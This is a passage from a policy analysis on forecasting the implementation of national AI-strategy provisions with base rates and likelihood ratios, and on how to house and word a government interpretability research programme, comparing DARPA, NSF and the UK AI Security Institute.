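4. Check for double counting. The base rate may already reflect a predictor, or two predictors may measure the same thing.
5. Write down the percentage, the date and a sentence of reasoning for each adjustment. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether a good forecast was luck.
6. Update when signs appear. The think tank CNAS (2017) recommended continuously updated forecasts after studying a State Department bureau's use of forecasting tournaments.

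### How to adjust a base rate

Adding or subtracting percentage points can push a forecast above 100% or below 0%. Odds avoid this problem. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

The odds form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, is then:

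odds after = odds before × the likelihood ratio of each predictor

A predictor's likelihood ratio is its frequency among provisions that agencies carried out, divided by its frequency among those they didn't. A ratio above 1 raises the forecast and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

No study has estimated these ratios for AI provisions, so a forecaster has to use judgement. The counts for Trump's 2019 order allow a rough calculation for deadlines, though. Four of the nine requirements that agencies verifiably met had no deadline, compared with eight of the other 14. The likelihood ratio for having no deadline is (4/9)/(8/14), or about 0.8. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.8, so the lack of a deadline could greatly lower the odds of implementation or even raise them somewhat.

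Published results often compare provisions that have a feature with provisions that lack it, which gives a different number from comparing them with the average provision. If a named lead doubles the odds of implementation and two-thirds of provisions have one, having a lead multiplies the average odds by only about 1.2, and lacking one multiplies them by about 0.6. Multiplying an average base rate by Kennedy's factor of 3.6 for named agencies would make the forecast much too high.

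### Two worked forecasts

The two provisions to forecast are the interpretability programme and the mechanism for sharing information about suspicious DNA customers. Each counts as implemented if public evidence shows that its output exists by 23 July 2027, two years after the Action Plan came out. For the interpretability programme, a call for proposals from an organisation acting for DARPA is enough.

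The starting rate is 27%, Lawrence and colleagues' figure for the 45 requirements of 2019 and 2020. It comes from binding documents, but it falls in the middle of the 20% to 33% range that suits a two-year question about a single task.

| | Interpretability programme | DNA customer information |
|---|---|---|
| Odds at a 27% base rate | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| Lead body | DARPA, with its own research budget: × 2 | OSTP, which can convene but has no programme budget: × 0.5 |
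| Required output | A call for proposals: × 1.5 | A mechanism that depends on private firms: × 0.6 |
| Deadline | None: × 0.8 | None: × 0.8 |
| Odds after adjustment | 0.87 | 0.087 |
| Forecast | 47% | 8% |

DARPA gets a ratio of 2, rather than the 1.2 for a named lead alone, because the ratio also covers its money and its past work on similar subjects. The ratios for the required output differ because DARPA can issue a call for proposals without outside agreement, whereas the DNA mechanism needs several companies to cooperate.

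The starting rate matters as much as the ratios. A summary of the same research, Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy* (2022), puts the share of requirements confirmed as implemented at "less than 40%". That is a ceiling, and a forecaster who read it as the rate would arrive at 62% and 14%. Other base rates give a wider spread:

| Starting rate | Ratio for no deadline | Interpretability programme | DNA customer information |
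|---|---|---|---|
| 7%: whole recommendations in the Action Plan after 13 months | 1 | 18% | 2% |
| 20%: rough estimate for single tasks in the Action Plan | 1 | 43% | 7% |
| 27%: the directives of 2019 and 2020 | 0.8 | 47% | 8% |
| 40%: the ceiling in Stanford HAI's summary | 0.8 | 62% | 14% |
| 52%: dated tasks in Biden's order after 90 days | 0.6 | 66% | 17% |

The ratio for having no deadline depends on which group of provisions the rate comes from. No provision in the Action Plan has a deadline, so its rates already reflect the lack of one. Some of the 2019 and 2020 requirements had deadlines, so the forecaster has to reduce their rates slightly for an undated provision. All the tasks that Stanford HAI checked at 90 days were due by then, so adjusting their rate requires the full difference between undated and dated provisions. In the 2019 order, the odds of implementation for undated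 requirements were 0.6 times those for dated ones.

The 27% includes only work that outsiders could confirm. Multiplying a forecast based on it by the chance that the work becomes public would count secrecy twice, unless the provision is more secret than most.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. It is (forecast − result)², where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The score for several forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

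Universities could apply to AI Forge by the summer of 2026, so the interpretability result is 1. As of 27 August 2026, the Wilson Center had found no mechanism for sharing information about DNA customers, so the second result is 0 for now.

| | Result | Score of the plain 27% | Score of the adjusted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability programme | 1 | 0.533 | 0.281 |
| DNA customer information | 0 so far | 0.073 | 0.006 |
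| Average | | 0.303 | 0.144 |

This example only shows how the arithmetic works. The adjusted forecasts score better, but that is not evidence that the method is accurate, because the ratios were chosen after the results were known. Anyone who knew the results could have scored almost perfectly by multiplying the odds by 100 for one provision and by 0.01 for the other.

Two forecasts would be too few to rank the methods in any case. If the DNA companies start sharing information by July 2027, the second result becomes 1. The adjusted forecasts would then average 0.56 and the plain base rate 0.53, so one surprise would reverse the ranking.

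Applying the same ratios to provisions they were not chosen to fit is slightly more informative. The centre for sharing AI security threats has a lead agency with a budget but depends on private firms, so its combined ratio is 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 and its forecast is 26%, almost the same as the base rate. The national research plan depends on OSTP but needs only a document. If a document gets the same 1.5 as a call for proposals, the plan's forecast is 18%. Neither the centre nor the plan is known to exist. Both forecasts are correctly below 50%, but so is the base rate, and the ratios barely changed the forecast for the centre.

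### Forecasting the later rungs

An output has to exist before anyone can use it, so the probabilities multiply:

P(in use) = P(output) × P(in use given output)

In July 2025, a forecaster might have given the interpretability programme a 47% chance of opening for applications within two years and, if it opened, an 80% chance of having funded teams at work by the same date. The chance of reaching the third rung was then 0.47 × 0.8, or about 38%. Once universities could apply, the first probability became 1 and the forecast rose to 80%, even if the second stayed the same.

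That second factor should be fairly high for AI Forge because the third rung needs only a few successful teams from a large pool of universities, even though most abstracts will probably fail. The main risks would affect every applicant, such as a budget cut or a long delay in negotiating subcontracts.

The fourth rung needs a third factor, the chance that funded research eventually helps operators predict when a model will fail, which is much harder to estimate. If that chance were one in five, the July 2025 forecast would have been about 8%. DARPA (2026) hopes that AI Forge will make it easier for frontier AI companies to invest in the same research. The forecaster also needs a later date for this rung, after the funded projects have finished.

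Each factor has to be conditional on the one before it. Multiplying by the overall share of government programmes that get used would be wrong, because that share already counts programmes that never opened.

### Updating when signs appear

New evidence changes the odds in the same way as the original predictors. If a workshop like the one DARPA held in January 2026 is three times as common before programmes that open as before those that don't, the odds rise from 0.87 to 2.6, and the forecast from 47% to 72%. If the ratio for DARPA's request for information in June is 5, the forecast then rises to 93%. The June ratio has to take the earlier workshop into account, because both steps were part of the same preparation.

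A lack of public progress is also evidence. Suppose agencies take some public step in the first year on 60% of the provisions they finish within two years, and on 20% of those they don't. A year with no public step then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, which lowers the forecast for sharing DNA customer information from 8% to about 4%. The ratio should be closer to 1 if officials could do most of the work in private.

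The framework for screening DNA orders shows how easily a forecaster can read too much into a lack of public evidence that a provision has been implemented. Trump had ordered a replacement for the framework, and by July 2026 it was 11 months late. That month, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reported that the service could not determine whether OSTP had finished the replacement. The Wilson Center did not find it in August either. The White House issued a new policy on 5 November, 15 months after the deadline.

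The new policy has the enforcement the Action Plan asked for. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. NIST will verify the screening software those suppliers use. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

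The provision on enforced screening has therefore moved from "not found" to an issued output, although the policy still applies only to life-sciences funding. A forecasting question would resolve "yes" if it asked only about enforcement, but not if it also required the plan's full coverage.

A forecast for the next stage of implementation should still be cautious. The policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, so a question about full use by July 2027 would probably resolve "no". NIST also has to write the screening standards, and the policy makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding".

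It is less clear how the policy should change the forecast for the sharing of customer information. It shows that officials are working on DNA security, which should raise the forecast. But suppliers now have to verify their customers and report concerns, and reports of flagged orders will go to federal authorities such as the FBI. Officials may decide that this makes a separate mechanism between companies unnecessary, which would lower the forecast. A ratio close to 1 therefore seems right until OSTP or the companies announce something.

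### Common errors

Multiplying likelihood ratios is only correct if each predictor adds information that the others don't. Research funders such as DARPA usually have their own budgets and issue calls for proposals, so multiplying the ratios of 2 and 1.5 partly double-counts the same advantage. If the second ratio added no information, the interpretability forecast would be 37%, down from 47%. A forecaster who suspects overlap but can't measure it could take the square root of the combined ratio, which would move both forecasts towards the base rate, to 36% and 15%.

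The small sample also makes the starting rate uncertain. If the 45 requirements were a random sample from a large group, the 95% interval around 27% would run from about 16% to 41%. With the same ratios, the interpretability forecast could then be from 31% to 63%. The real uncertainty is larger because the requirements come from only three documents and because agencies' behaviour changes over time. For example, the number of published AI plans rose sharply between 2022 and 2024.

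Counting secret work as failure can make a factor appear to predict implementation when it doesn't. If intelligence agencies and civilian agencies each carry out 40% of their provisions, but outsiders can see a quarter of the completed intelligence work and nine-tenths of the civilian work, the measured rates would be 10% and 36%. A researcher would wrongly conclude that giving a provision to a civilian agency multiplies its odds of implementation by about five.

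Agencies can also relabel existing work, so a forecaster has to decide beforehand whether such work counts. Under the 2024 framework, for example, DNA suppliers were already supposed to report suspicious orders. An official could describe the new policy's reports to the FBI as the customer-sharing mechanism, and it would be unclear whether the forecast should resolve "yes", because the earlier sample question says only that companies "can share information about suspicious customers", not with whom. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the provision as data sharing "between nucleic acid synthesis providers", so the question should require that companies share the information with each other.

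### A test on the next national plan

Researchers could estimate the ratios properly the next time a government publishes an AI strategy. They would need to start within weeks, before agencies had done much to implement it.

First, two people would separately divide the plan into provisions using the same written rules, then settle their differences. For each provision they would record the predictors: the named lead agency, whether it controls a suitable budget, how many outside bodies have to agree, the type of output, any deadline, and whether the agency had already requested or begun the task. They should take the last of these only from documents that predate the plan. If they judged an agency's willingness after seeing what it did, the predictor would be bound to look accurate.

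They would then publish three sets of probabilities for outputs after one year and after two: the base rate for every provision, forecasts from ratios fixed in advance, and the judgement of experienced forecasters who had only read the plan. Comparing the Brier scores would show whether the ratios improve on the base rate and on the forecasters' judgement.

People who have not seen the forecasts should score the results. They could use Stanford HAI's categories, but provisions that outsiders cannot verify need a separate check. GAO could examine a random sample of these provisions and, without revealing secret details, report how many were complete. Researchers could then estimate how much finished work outsiders miss.

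Once they have the results, the researchers could fit a logistic regression, which estimates how much each predictor changes the odds when the others stay the same. This handles overlap between predictors much better than choosing a ratio for each one separately. They should then test the fitted model on a different plan, because a model nearly always performs well on the data used to build it.

A single plan probably has too few provisions to show how much an agency's budget matters. Suppose a plan has 100 provisions, half of them led by an agency with its own budget, and agencies complete 17 of those 50 and 10 of the other 50. The odds of completion are then about twice as high with a budget, but the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.8 to 5.1, which includes 1, meaning no effect. With four such plans and the same completion rates, the interval would narrow to between 1.3 and 3.2.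 Researchers could reach that sample size sooner by pooling strategies from several countries, though an agency's budget may matter less in a country where ministers can move money more easily.

Some predictors can't be tested on certain plans. The Action Plan, for instance, can't be used to compare provisions with and without deadlines. A government could make that comparison possible by setting a date for every provision and publishing the dates for a randomly chosen half. Drafters could not then reserve deadlines for the easy tasks, so a higher completion rate among the provisions with published dates would be good evidence that deadlines themselves help.

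The Wilson Center suggests that Congress could require regular public reports on the implementation of the plan's 103 recommendations. These reports would make scoring much easier, but independent reviewers would have to check them because the White House often called tasks complete when outsiders could not confirm it.

Forecasters could begin a smaller test now, using the 96 Action Plan recommendations that the Wilson Center did not count as complete in August 2026. They could publish the probability that each will be completed by August 2027, with reasons, and score their forecasts after an audit that month.

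## Where to put an interpretability programme in a plan, and how to word it

Unlike a forecaster, someone who drafts a strategy or comments on a draft can change a provision's wording, and needs to know which changes would make an agency more likely to do the work. For an interpretability programme, the choice of lead agency comes first, because it largely determines the funding, the research problems and who may apply.

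### Three possible homes

A government could give the programme to a defence research agency such as DARPA, a civilian science funder such as NSF, or a safety institute that tests AI models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

AI Forge opened for applications about a year after the AI Action Plan came out, probably because DARPA had money it could redirect and a history of similar work. The White House had also given the Defense Department a reason to care about interpretability by tying it to uses in which an unpredictable model could get people killed. The White House relied on the department throughout the plan. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* counts about 19 recommended actions that cite the department, only five of which concern the department's own internal workings.

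A defence agency can also convene companies, as DARPA did with eight frontier developers. This matters for interpretability because much of the research needs access to model internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

The first drawback is the restriction on who may take part. Only American universities and military academies can lead an AI Forge project. According to GovSignals, a researcher on an H-1B work visa can be a project's technical lead but not its principal investigator. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, has to file a written justification, upload two identity documents and get approval before the pitch stage. Many of the graduate students who do AI research at American universities are foreign nationals, so some teams will probably leave out good people to avoid the paperwork.

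Military needs also shape the choice of problems. Of the 13 government sponsors that GovSignals lists for AI Forge, all but NSF and CAISI are military or intelligence bodies. Those 11 bodies have little reason to ask why a model wrongly rejects a benefits claim, or why a chatbot encourages a distressed teenager to harm himself. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wanted the DARPA programme to take on areas that industry neglects, such as interactions between several AI agents. DARPA did look for neglected problems, but only ones that matter for national security.

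The best argument for the defence setting is that interpretability methods are general. The military and the public use many of the same language models, so a method that finds the mechanism behind a bad targeting recommendation might also find the one behind a bad medical answer. AI Forge expects teams to release their work under permissive open-source licences, so a hospital could use these methods too.

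However, a method can work in the laboratory and still fail to help the people who rely on it. A benefits officer with ten minutes per case needs a different explanation than an intelligence analyst who has a day. Research with benefits officers needs funding, but AI Forge's teams must demonstrate their results to a council that answers mainly to military sponsors. The defence setting therefore seems to be a small drawback for basic research on a model's internal mechanisms and a much larger one for research on whether explanations help people outside the military.

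NSF has nearly the opposite strengths. Researchers propose their own questions, other scientists review them, and the work doesn't need a military customer. In 2023, NSF awarded $10.9 million for research on safe AI systems through a programme it ran with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. But the President's 2027 budget request would cut NSF's funding by more than half. NSF also has no operators of its own waiting for a tool, so a programme there could produce good papers without changing how anyone uses AI.

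### The Alignment Project

AISI's Alignment Project is the best test so far of whether a safety institute is a good place for this kind of research. Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend and to keep them under human control, so it is broader than interpretability. AISI launched the project in July 2025 with just over £15 million.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and spent several weeks helping those applicants improve their plans and budgets. In February 2026 it announced awards to 60 projects, which span eight countries according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By then new partners had increased the fund to £27 million.

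The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and the average works out at about £450,000. Recipients can also get advice from AISI researchers and access to cloud computing. The 15 other backers include Canada's and Australia's safety institutes, two British public research funders, several philanthropic funds, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

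A drafter can use these numbers to choose a sum. If the 41 shortlisted projects that missed out would have cost the same on average as the funded ones, another £18 million would have paid for all of them. Some presumably deserved to miss out, so £18 million is an upper limit on the cost of funding the good ones.

The project is much more open than AI Forge. Teams at Yale, MIT and Stanford received awards, and one went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero could not lead an AI Forge project because it is not a university.

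Interpretability can end up as a small part of a broader programme at a safety institute as easily as at a defence agency. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Our priority research areas* sets two goals: to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and to design systems that don't try. Interpretability could help with both, but a funder could pursue either without it. None of the three projects AISI chose to illustrate the range of its awards is mainly about explaining what happens inside an existing model. In the first, LawZero is building a system whose parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect its reasoning. The second applies the economics of incentives to AI, and the third aims to make model training more predictable.

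AISI took about seven months from launch to announce awards. At the same pace, AI Forge would announce its first awards in early 2027, so the lack of any known award by December 2026 is not yet evidence that a defence agency is slower.

AISI's record is weaker on continuity. In February 2026 the institute and the government both said a second round would open that summer. AISI now says on the project's page that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although it expects to run other academic grants.

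Several people behind the project have also left. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and two members of the team that ran the Alignment Project are among the founders of Resolution, a new non-profit for alignment research. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gives family reasons for leaving and says he will keep advising the institute. It is unclear whether the departures were related to the missing second round. Either way, a programme is easy to interrupt if it depends on a few specialists whom companies and charities also want to hire.

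The institute itself does not lack money. The government's October 2026 package gives AISI £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Those listed purposes don't specify how much will reach outside researchers.

The Alignment Project's partners create a different problem, a possible conflict of interest. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the fund, and alignment research could show that OpenAI's methods don't work. AISI reduces this risk by having expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the proposals. The field is small enough that conflicts can also arise without companies. Bengio, for example, sits on the project's advisory board.

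In return, a safety institute offers a short route from research to decisions. Irving describes AISI's research as translating "unusually directly into policy and action", and recalls advising on the technical wording of international commitments by AI companies in his first days there. He was recruiting his replacement when he wrote this, so he had a reason to promote AISI, but the claim is plausible because an institute that tests models can try out a new interpretability method on the next model it receives.

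| | DARPA | NSF | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Large research budget that managers can redirect | Large budget, under threat of a deep cut | £27 million in the first round, partly from companies |
| Who can lead a project | American universities and military academies | Mostly American universities | Researchers in many countries, including at non-profits |
| Who shapes the problems | Mainly military and intelligence sponsors | Researchers and their peers | The institute and its advisers |
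| Likely first users | Military operators | Other researchers | Model testers and ministers |
| Main weakness | Little work on harms to the public | Nobody waiting to use the results | Few key staff and no second round so far |

In the United States, DARPA should probably lead the research on internal mechanisms for now, and NSF should get a separate provision, with its own money, for research on harms to the public, because a joint provision would let each agency wait for the other. CAISI's budget is too small to fund research, but it could try out the results in its tests. In Britain, AISI is the obvious lead, with a science funder to run the grants. *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, published when AISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, announced a smaller scheme of about 20 grants on this model with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main civilian funder.

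### A new programme or a new body

AI Forge and the Alignment Project are new programmes inside existing bodies. Before the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had gained experience from the scheme with UKRI and from the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025. AISI's *Grants* describes the fund as offering £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and non-profits in Britain and abroad. AISI therefore had application forms, contracts and reviewers before it had £27 million to spend.

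A new body needs a head, staff and legal authority before it can fund anything, and it may stay fragile for years. The Action Plan mentions CAISI 17 times, by IAPS's count, although CAISI's survival had recently been in doubt. A year later, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CAISI had no permanent head.

AISI is the main counterexample, since it was new in 2023 and now has more than 100 technical staff. It had the support of two prime ministers and unusual freedom to hire. A drafter who can't count on both should use an existing agency.

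Resolution's founders want a new organisation for a different reason. They think it should be outside both government and the AI companies, so that it is free to sound the alarm if alignment turns out to be harder than people hope ("We might need to yell"). They also argue that one large organisation can afford the security that companies may demand before sharing their best models. They hope to raise $100 million to $150 million at first. A strategy can't create such a group, but its drafter can let non-profits apply for the programme's funding.

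To stop an existing agency from relabelling projects it already funds, the provision should require new awards.

### Which chapter

Officials tend to read the chapters that concern them, so a measure's place in the plan could affect which officials adopt it. The White House put the interpretability recommendation in the Action Plan's chapter on accelerating innovation, not the one on security, even though it chose a defence agency to lead the work and gave a military reason for it.

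That may have been shrewd. Jenny Marron of IAPS noticed that the three executive orders signed on publication day covered only parts of the plan that promote American AI. She asked whether the security measures would also get orders, while agencies were losing money and staff.

British ministers have also presented safety research as a way to help the industry grow. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, it called lack of trust one of the largest barriers to AI adoption and said that solving alignment would remove that barrier. AISI did well under this argument, and also after the emphasis had moved to threats by October 2026, when two-thirds of the money that EconoTimes itemised went to security programmes.

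Nobody has measured whether the chapter in which an interpretability programme appears affects its implementation. A drafter should probably put the programme in the chapter that the lead agency's budget officials will read, and list it only once. Repeating it elsewhere makes it look more important but leaves two entries to track.

### First output, date and report

The first output should be something the agency can issue without much help and outsiders can see, such as a call for proposals. A study of research needs would be even easier to issue, but the agency could do nothing further once it was published. The provision should therefore state that the next step after the call is to sign awards.

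The AI Security Institute (AISI) published dates for each stage of the Alignment Project in advance. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set a deadline of 10 September 2025 for first applications, with results due a week later and final decisions expected between 5 and 19 November. The public announcement came three months after that, although AISI may have told applicants sooner. Dates like these let outsiders see at which stage a programme has slowed down. AISI also pays grants monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones. This makes reporting hard to skip but is difficult for small non-profits without savings, so the guidance allows advance payment in exceptional cases.

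The owner's report should give facts that others can check, such as the names of funded teams and the amounts. The White House's claims about Biden's order show why just stating that a task is complete isn't enough. The owner should report on fixed dates, even when nothing has happened, so that a missing report is a warning. The agency could also address the head of government publicly. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) did this as directors of Britain's AI Security Institute in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

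### Rewriting a weak provision

Many strategies contain a sentence like this one:

> Consider supporting interpretability research.

It names no owner and requires no output. A stronger American version would be:

> DARPA will commit at least $20 million from its existing research budget to new research into what happens inside AI models and why they produce the outputs they do. DARPA, or an organisation acting for it, will open a call for proposals within 12 months of this plan's publication and sign the first awards within 20 months. DARPA will report publicly every six months, whether or not there is progress, on the steps completed, the projects funded and the amount awarded to each project.

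The sum would pay for 13 projects at the $1.5 million cap in AI Forge's first cycle. The first date gives DARPA about as long as it took to open AI Forge. The second is eight months later, which allows the seven months AISI needed and one to spare. The definition excludes projects that only test a model from outside, so DARPA could not meet the target with general work on reliability.

| Change | What it should do | How good the evidence is |
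|---|---|---|
| "Will fund" instead of "consider supporting" | Makes inaction count as failure | Fair: agencies responded more to specific orders, but those orders were binding |
| A named owner | Tells one agency that the job is its own | Good for prediction, weak for cause, since drafters often name agencies that want the task |
| A minimum sum | Prevents a token programme | Weak: no study isolates it, and a strategy provides no money |
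| A call for proposals as first output | Gives the agency a step it can take by itself | Fair: agencies finish documents more often than joint or costly work |
| Dates | Show when the work is late | Weak: deadlines speed up agencies modestly, and many pass unmet |
| A public report every six months | Lets outsiders notice delay and ask about it | Suggestive: some agencies posted missing AI inventories after researchers published the gaps |

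These changes can also get the sentence cut, because a budget office may accept "consider supporting" without comment but object to $20 million. Suppose the weak sentence has an 80% chance of surviving into the final plan and, if it does, a 25% chance of leading to a real research programme, which gives 20% overall. If the rewrite doubles the odds of a programme (from 1:3 to 2:3), the 25% becomes 40%, but if the sum and dates cut the chance of survival to 50%, the overall chance is still 20%. If the rewrite raises the 25% only to 32%, the overall chance falls to 16%, and the drafter would have done better to keep the original sentence.

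The numbers are invented, but the problem is common enough that a drafter should decide beforehand what to give up. The date for signing awards is a sensible first concession, because the evidence that deadlines help is weak. The sum could come next if the agency has promised the money elsewhere, such as in its budget documents. The drafter should give up the firm verb and the required output last.

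### Requiring someone to use the result

A drafter who wants a high implementation rate can easily get one by asking for reports, since trackers would count the request as implemented even if the resulting document were as empty as the Energy Department's plan for regulating AI.

Suppose agencies finish 90% of the reports in a plan, but people use only 10% of the finished ones. Then 9% of the planned reports get used. If another plan had harder measures, and agencies finished half of them and people used half of those, 25% would get used, even though the plan's implementation rate would be only 50%.

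The interpretability provision above could fail in this way too. DARPA could fund 13 good projects and publish every report on time while no official ever looked at the results. A second provision should therefore attach the research to a decision that officials have to make anyway:

> Within 12 months of this plan's publication, CAISI will publish a test of how well operators can predict when an AI model will fail. Starting 36 months after publication, an official who buys or renews a frontier AI model for decisions that affect people's lives or legal rights must consider that model's test result and record in writing how it affected the purchase. Each year, every department will publish the number of such purchases, the number for which a result was available, and the number in which the result changed the choice or the contract.

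In the test, two groups of operators could see a model attempt some tasks and then estimate the probability that it will fail each of 200 new ones. One group would also get explanations from an interpretability method. CAISI would then compare the two groups' Brier scores. If the group with explanations does no better, the explanations haven't helped, however convincing they seemed. From the result, a buyer would learn how predictable the model is, and researchers would learn whether their method is useful.

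"Consider" is a weak verb in the first provision, but it is reasonable here because the official must consider a specific result and write down the consequence. Requiring models to pass would be premature, since interpretability methods do not yet scale well and every model might fail. The 36 months give the first funded teams enough time to finish. If DARPA signed their awards in month 20 and the projects took a year, they would finish about 32 months after publication.

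There is little direct evidence that such a duty would change purchases. Officials could copy the same sentence into every file. The annual count is meant to expose this, because a department that bought 50 models and never changed a contract would have to report it. CAISI also could not test every important model, even with the budget NIST requested. But departments tend to buy the same few models, so one test result could inform many purchases.

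This provision needs agreement from more parties than a call for proposals does, including the budget office, procurement lawyers and companies that would have to give access to their models. It is therefore less likely to be carried out, and a drafter should accept that. Keeping it separate from the research provision prevents a dispute over purchasing rules from delaying the grants.

### When a strategy is the wrong vehicle

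A non-binding strategy works best when an agency already has the money and the interest and mainly needs approval to start, as with DARPA and AI Forge. The purchasing duty is different, because contracting staff follow procurement rules and OMB's memos, whatever a strategy recommends.

For the purchasing duty, the strategy should direct OMB to change the rules by a set date, or the drafter should skip the strategy and ask for the rule directly. The White House took the direct route when it issued an executive order on ideological bias in the models agencies buy. The new policy on synthetic DNA works similarly, by attaching conditions to federal research money. These rules apply only to those who sell to the government or take its money, and a later administration can rewrite them.

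A budget line is better when the work costs more than the agency can redirect. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the package containing AISI's £120 million four days before the budget, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes it as additional money. In the United States, supporters of interpretability research could ask the appropriations committees to direct "no less than" a given sum to it, rather than "up to" that sum.

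The government needs a statute to compel a company to do something, such as open a model's internals to researchers, or to ensure that an institute outlasts the president who set it up. IAPS wanted Congress to put CAISI into law for this reason, and to give it adequate resources. But a statute without money or anyone to enforce it can do worse than a strategy, as the missed deadlines in the AI in Government Act show.

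Someone with limited time should find out whether an agency wants the programme before working on the wording. If one does, a clear sentence in the strategy may be enough to get it started. Otherwise, the time is better spent persuading an appropriations committee.
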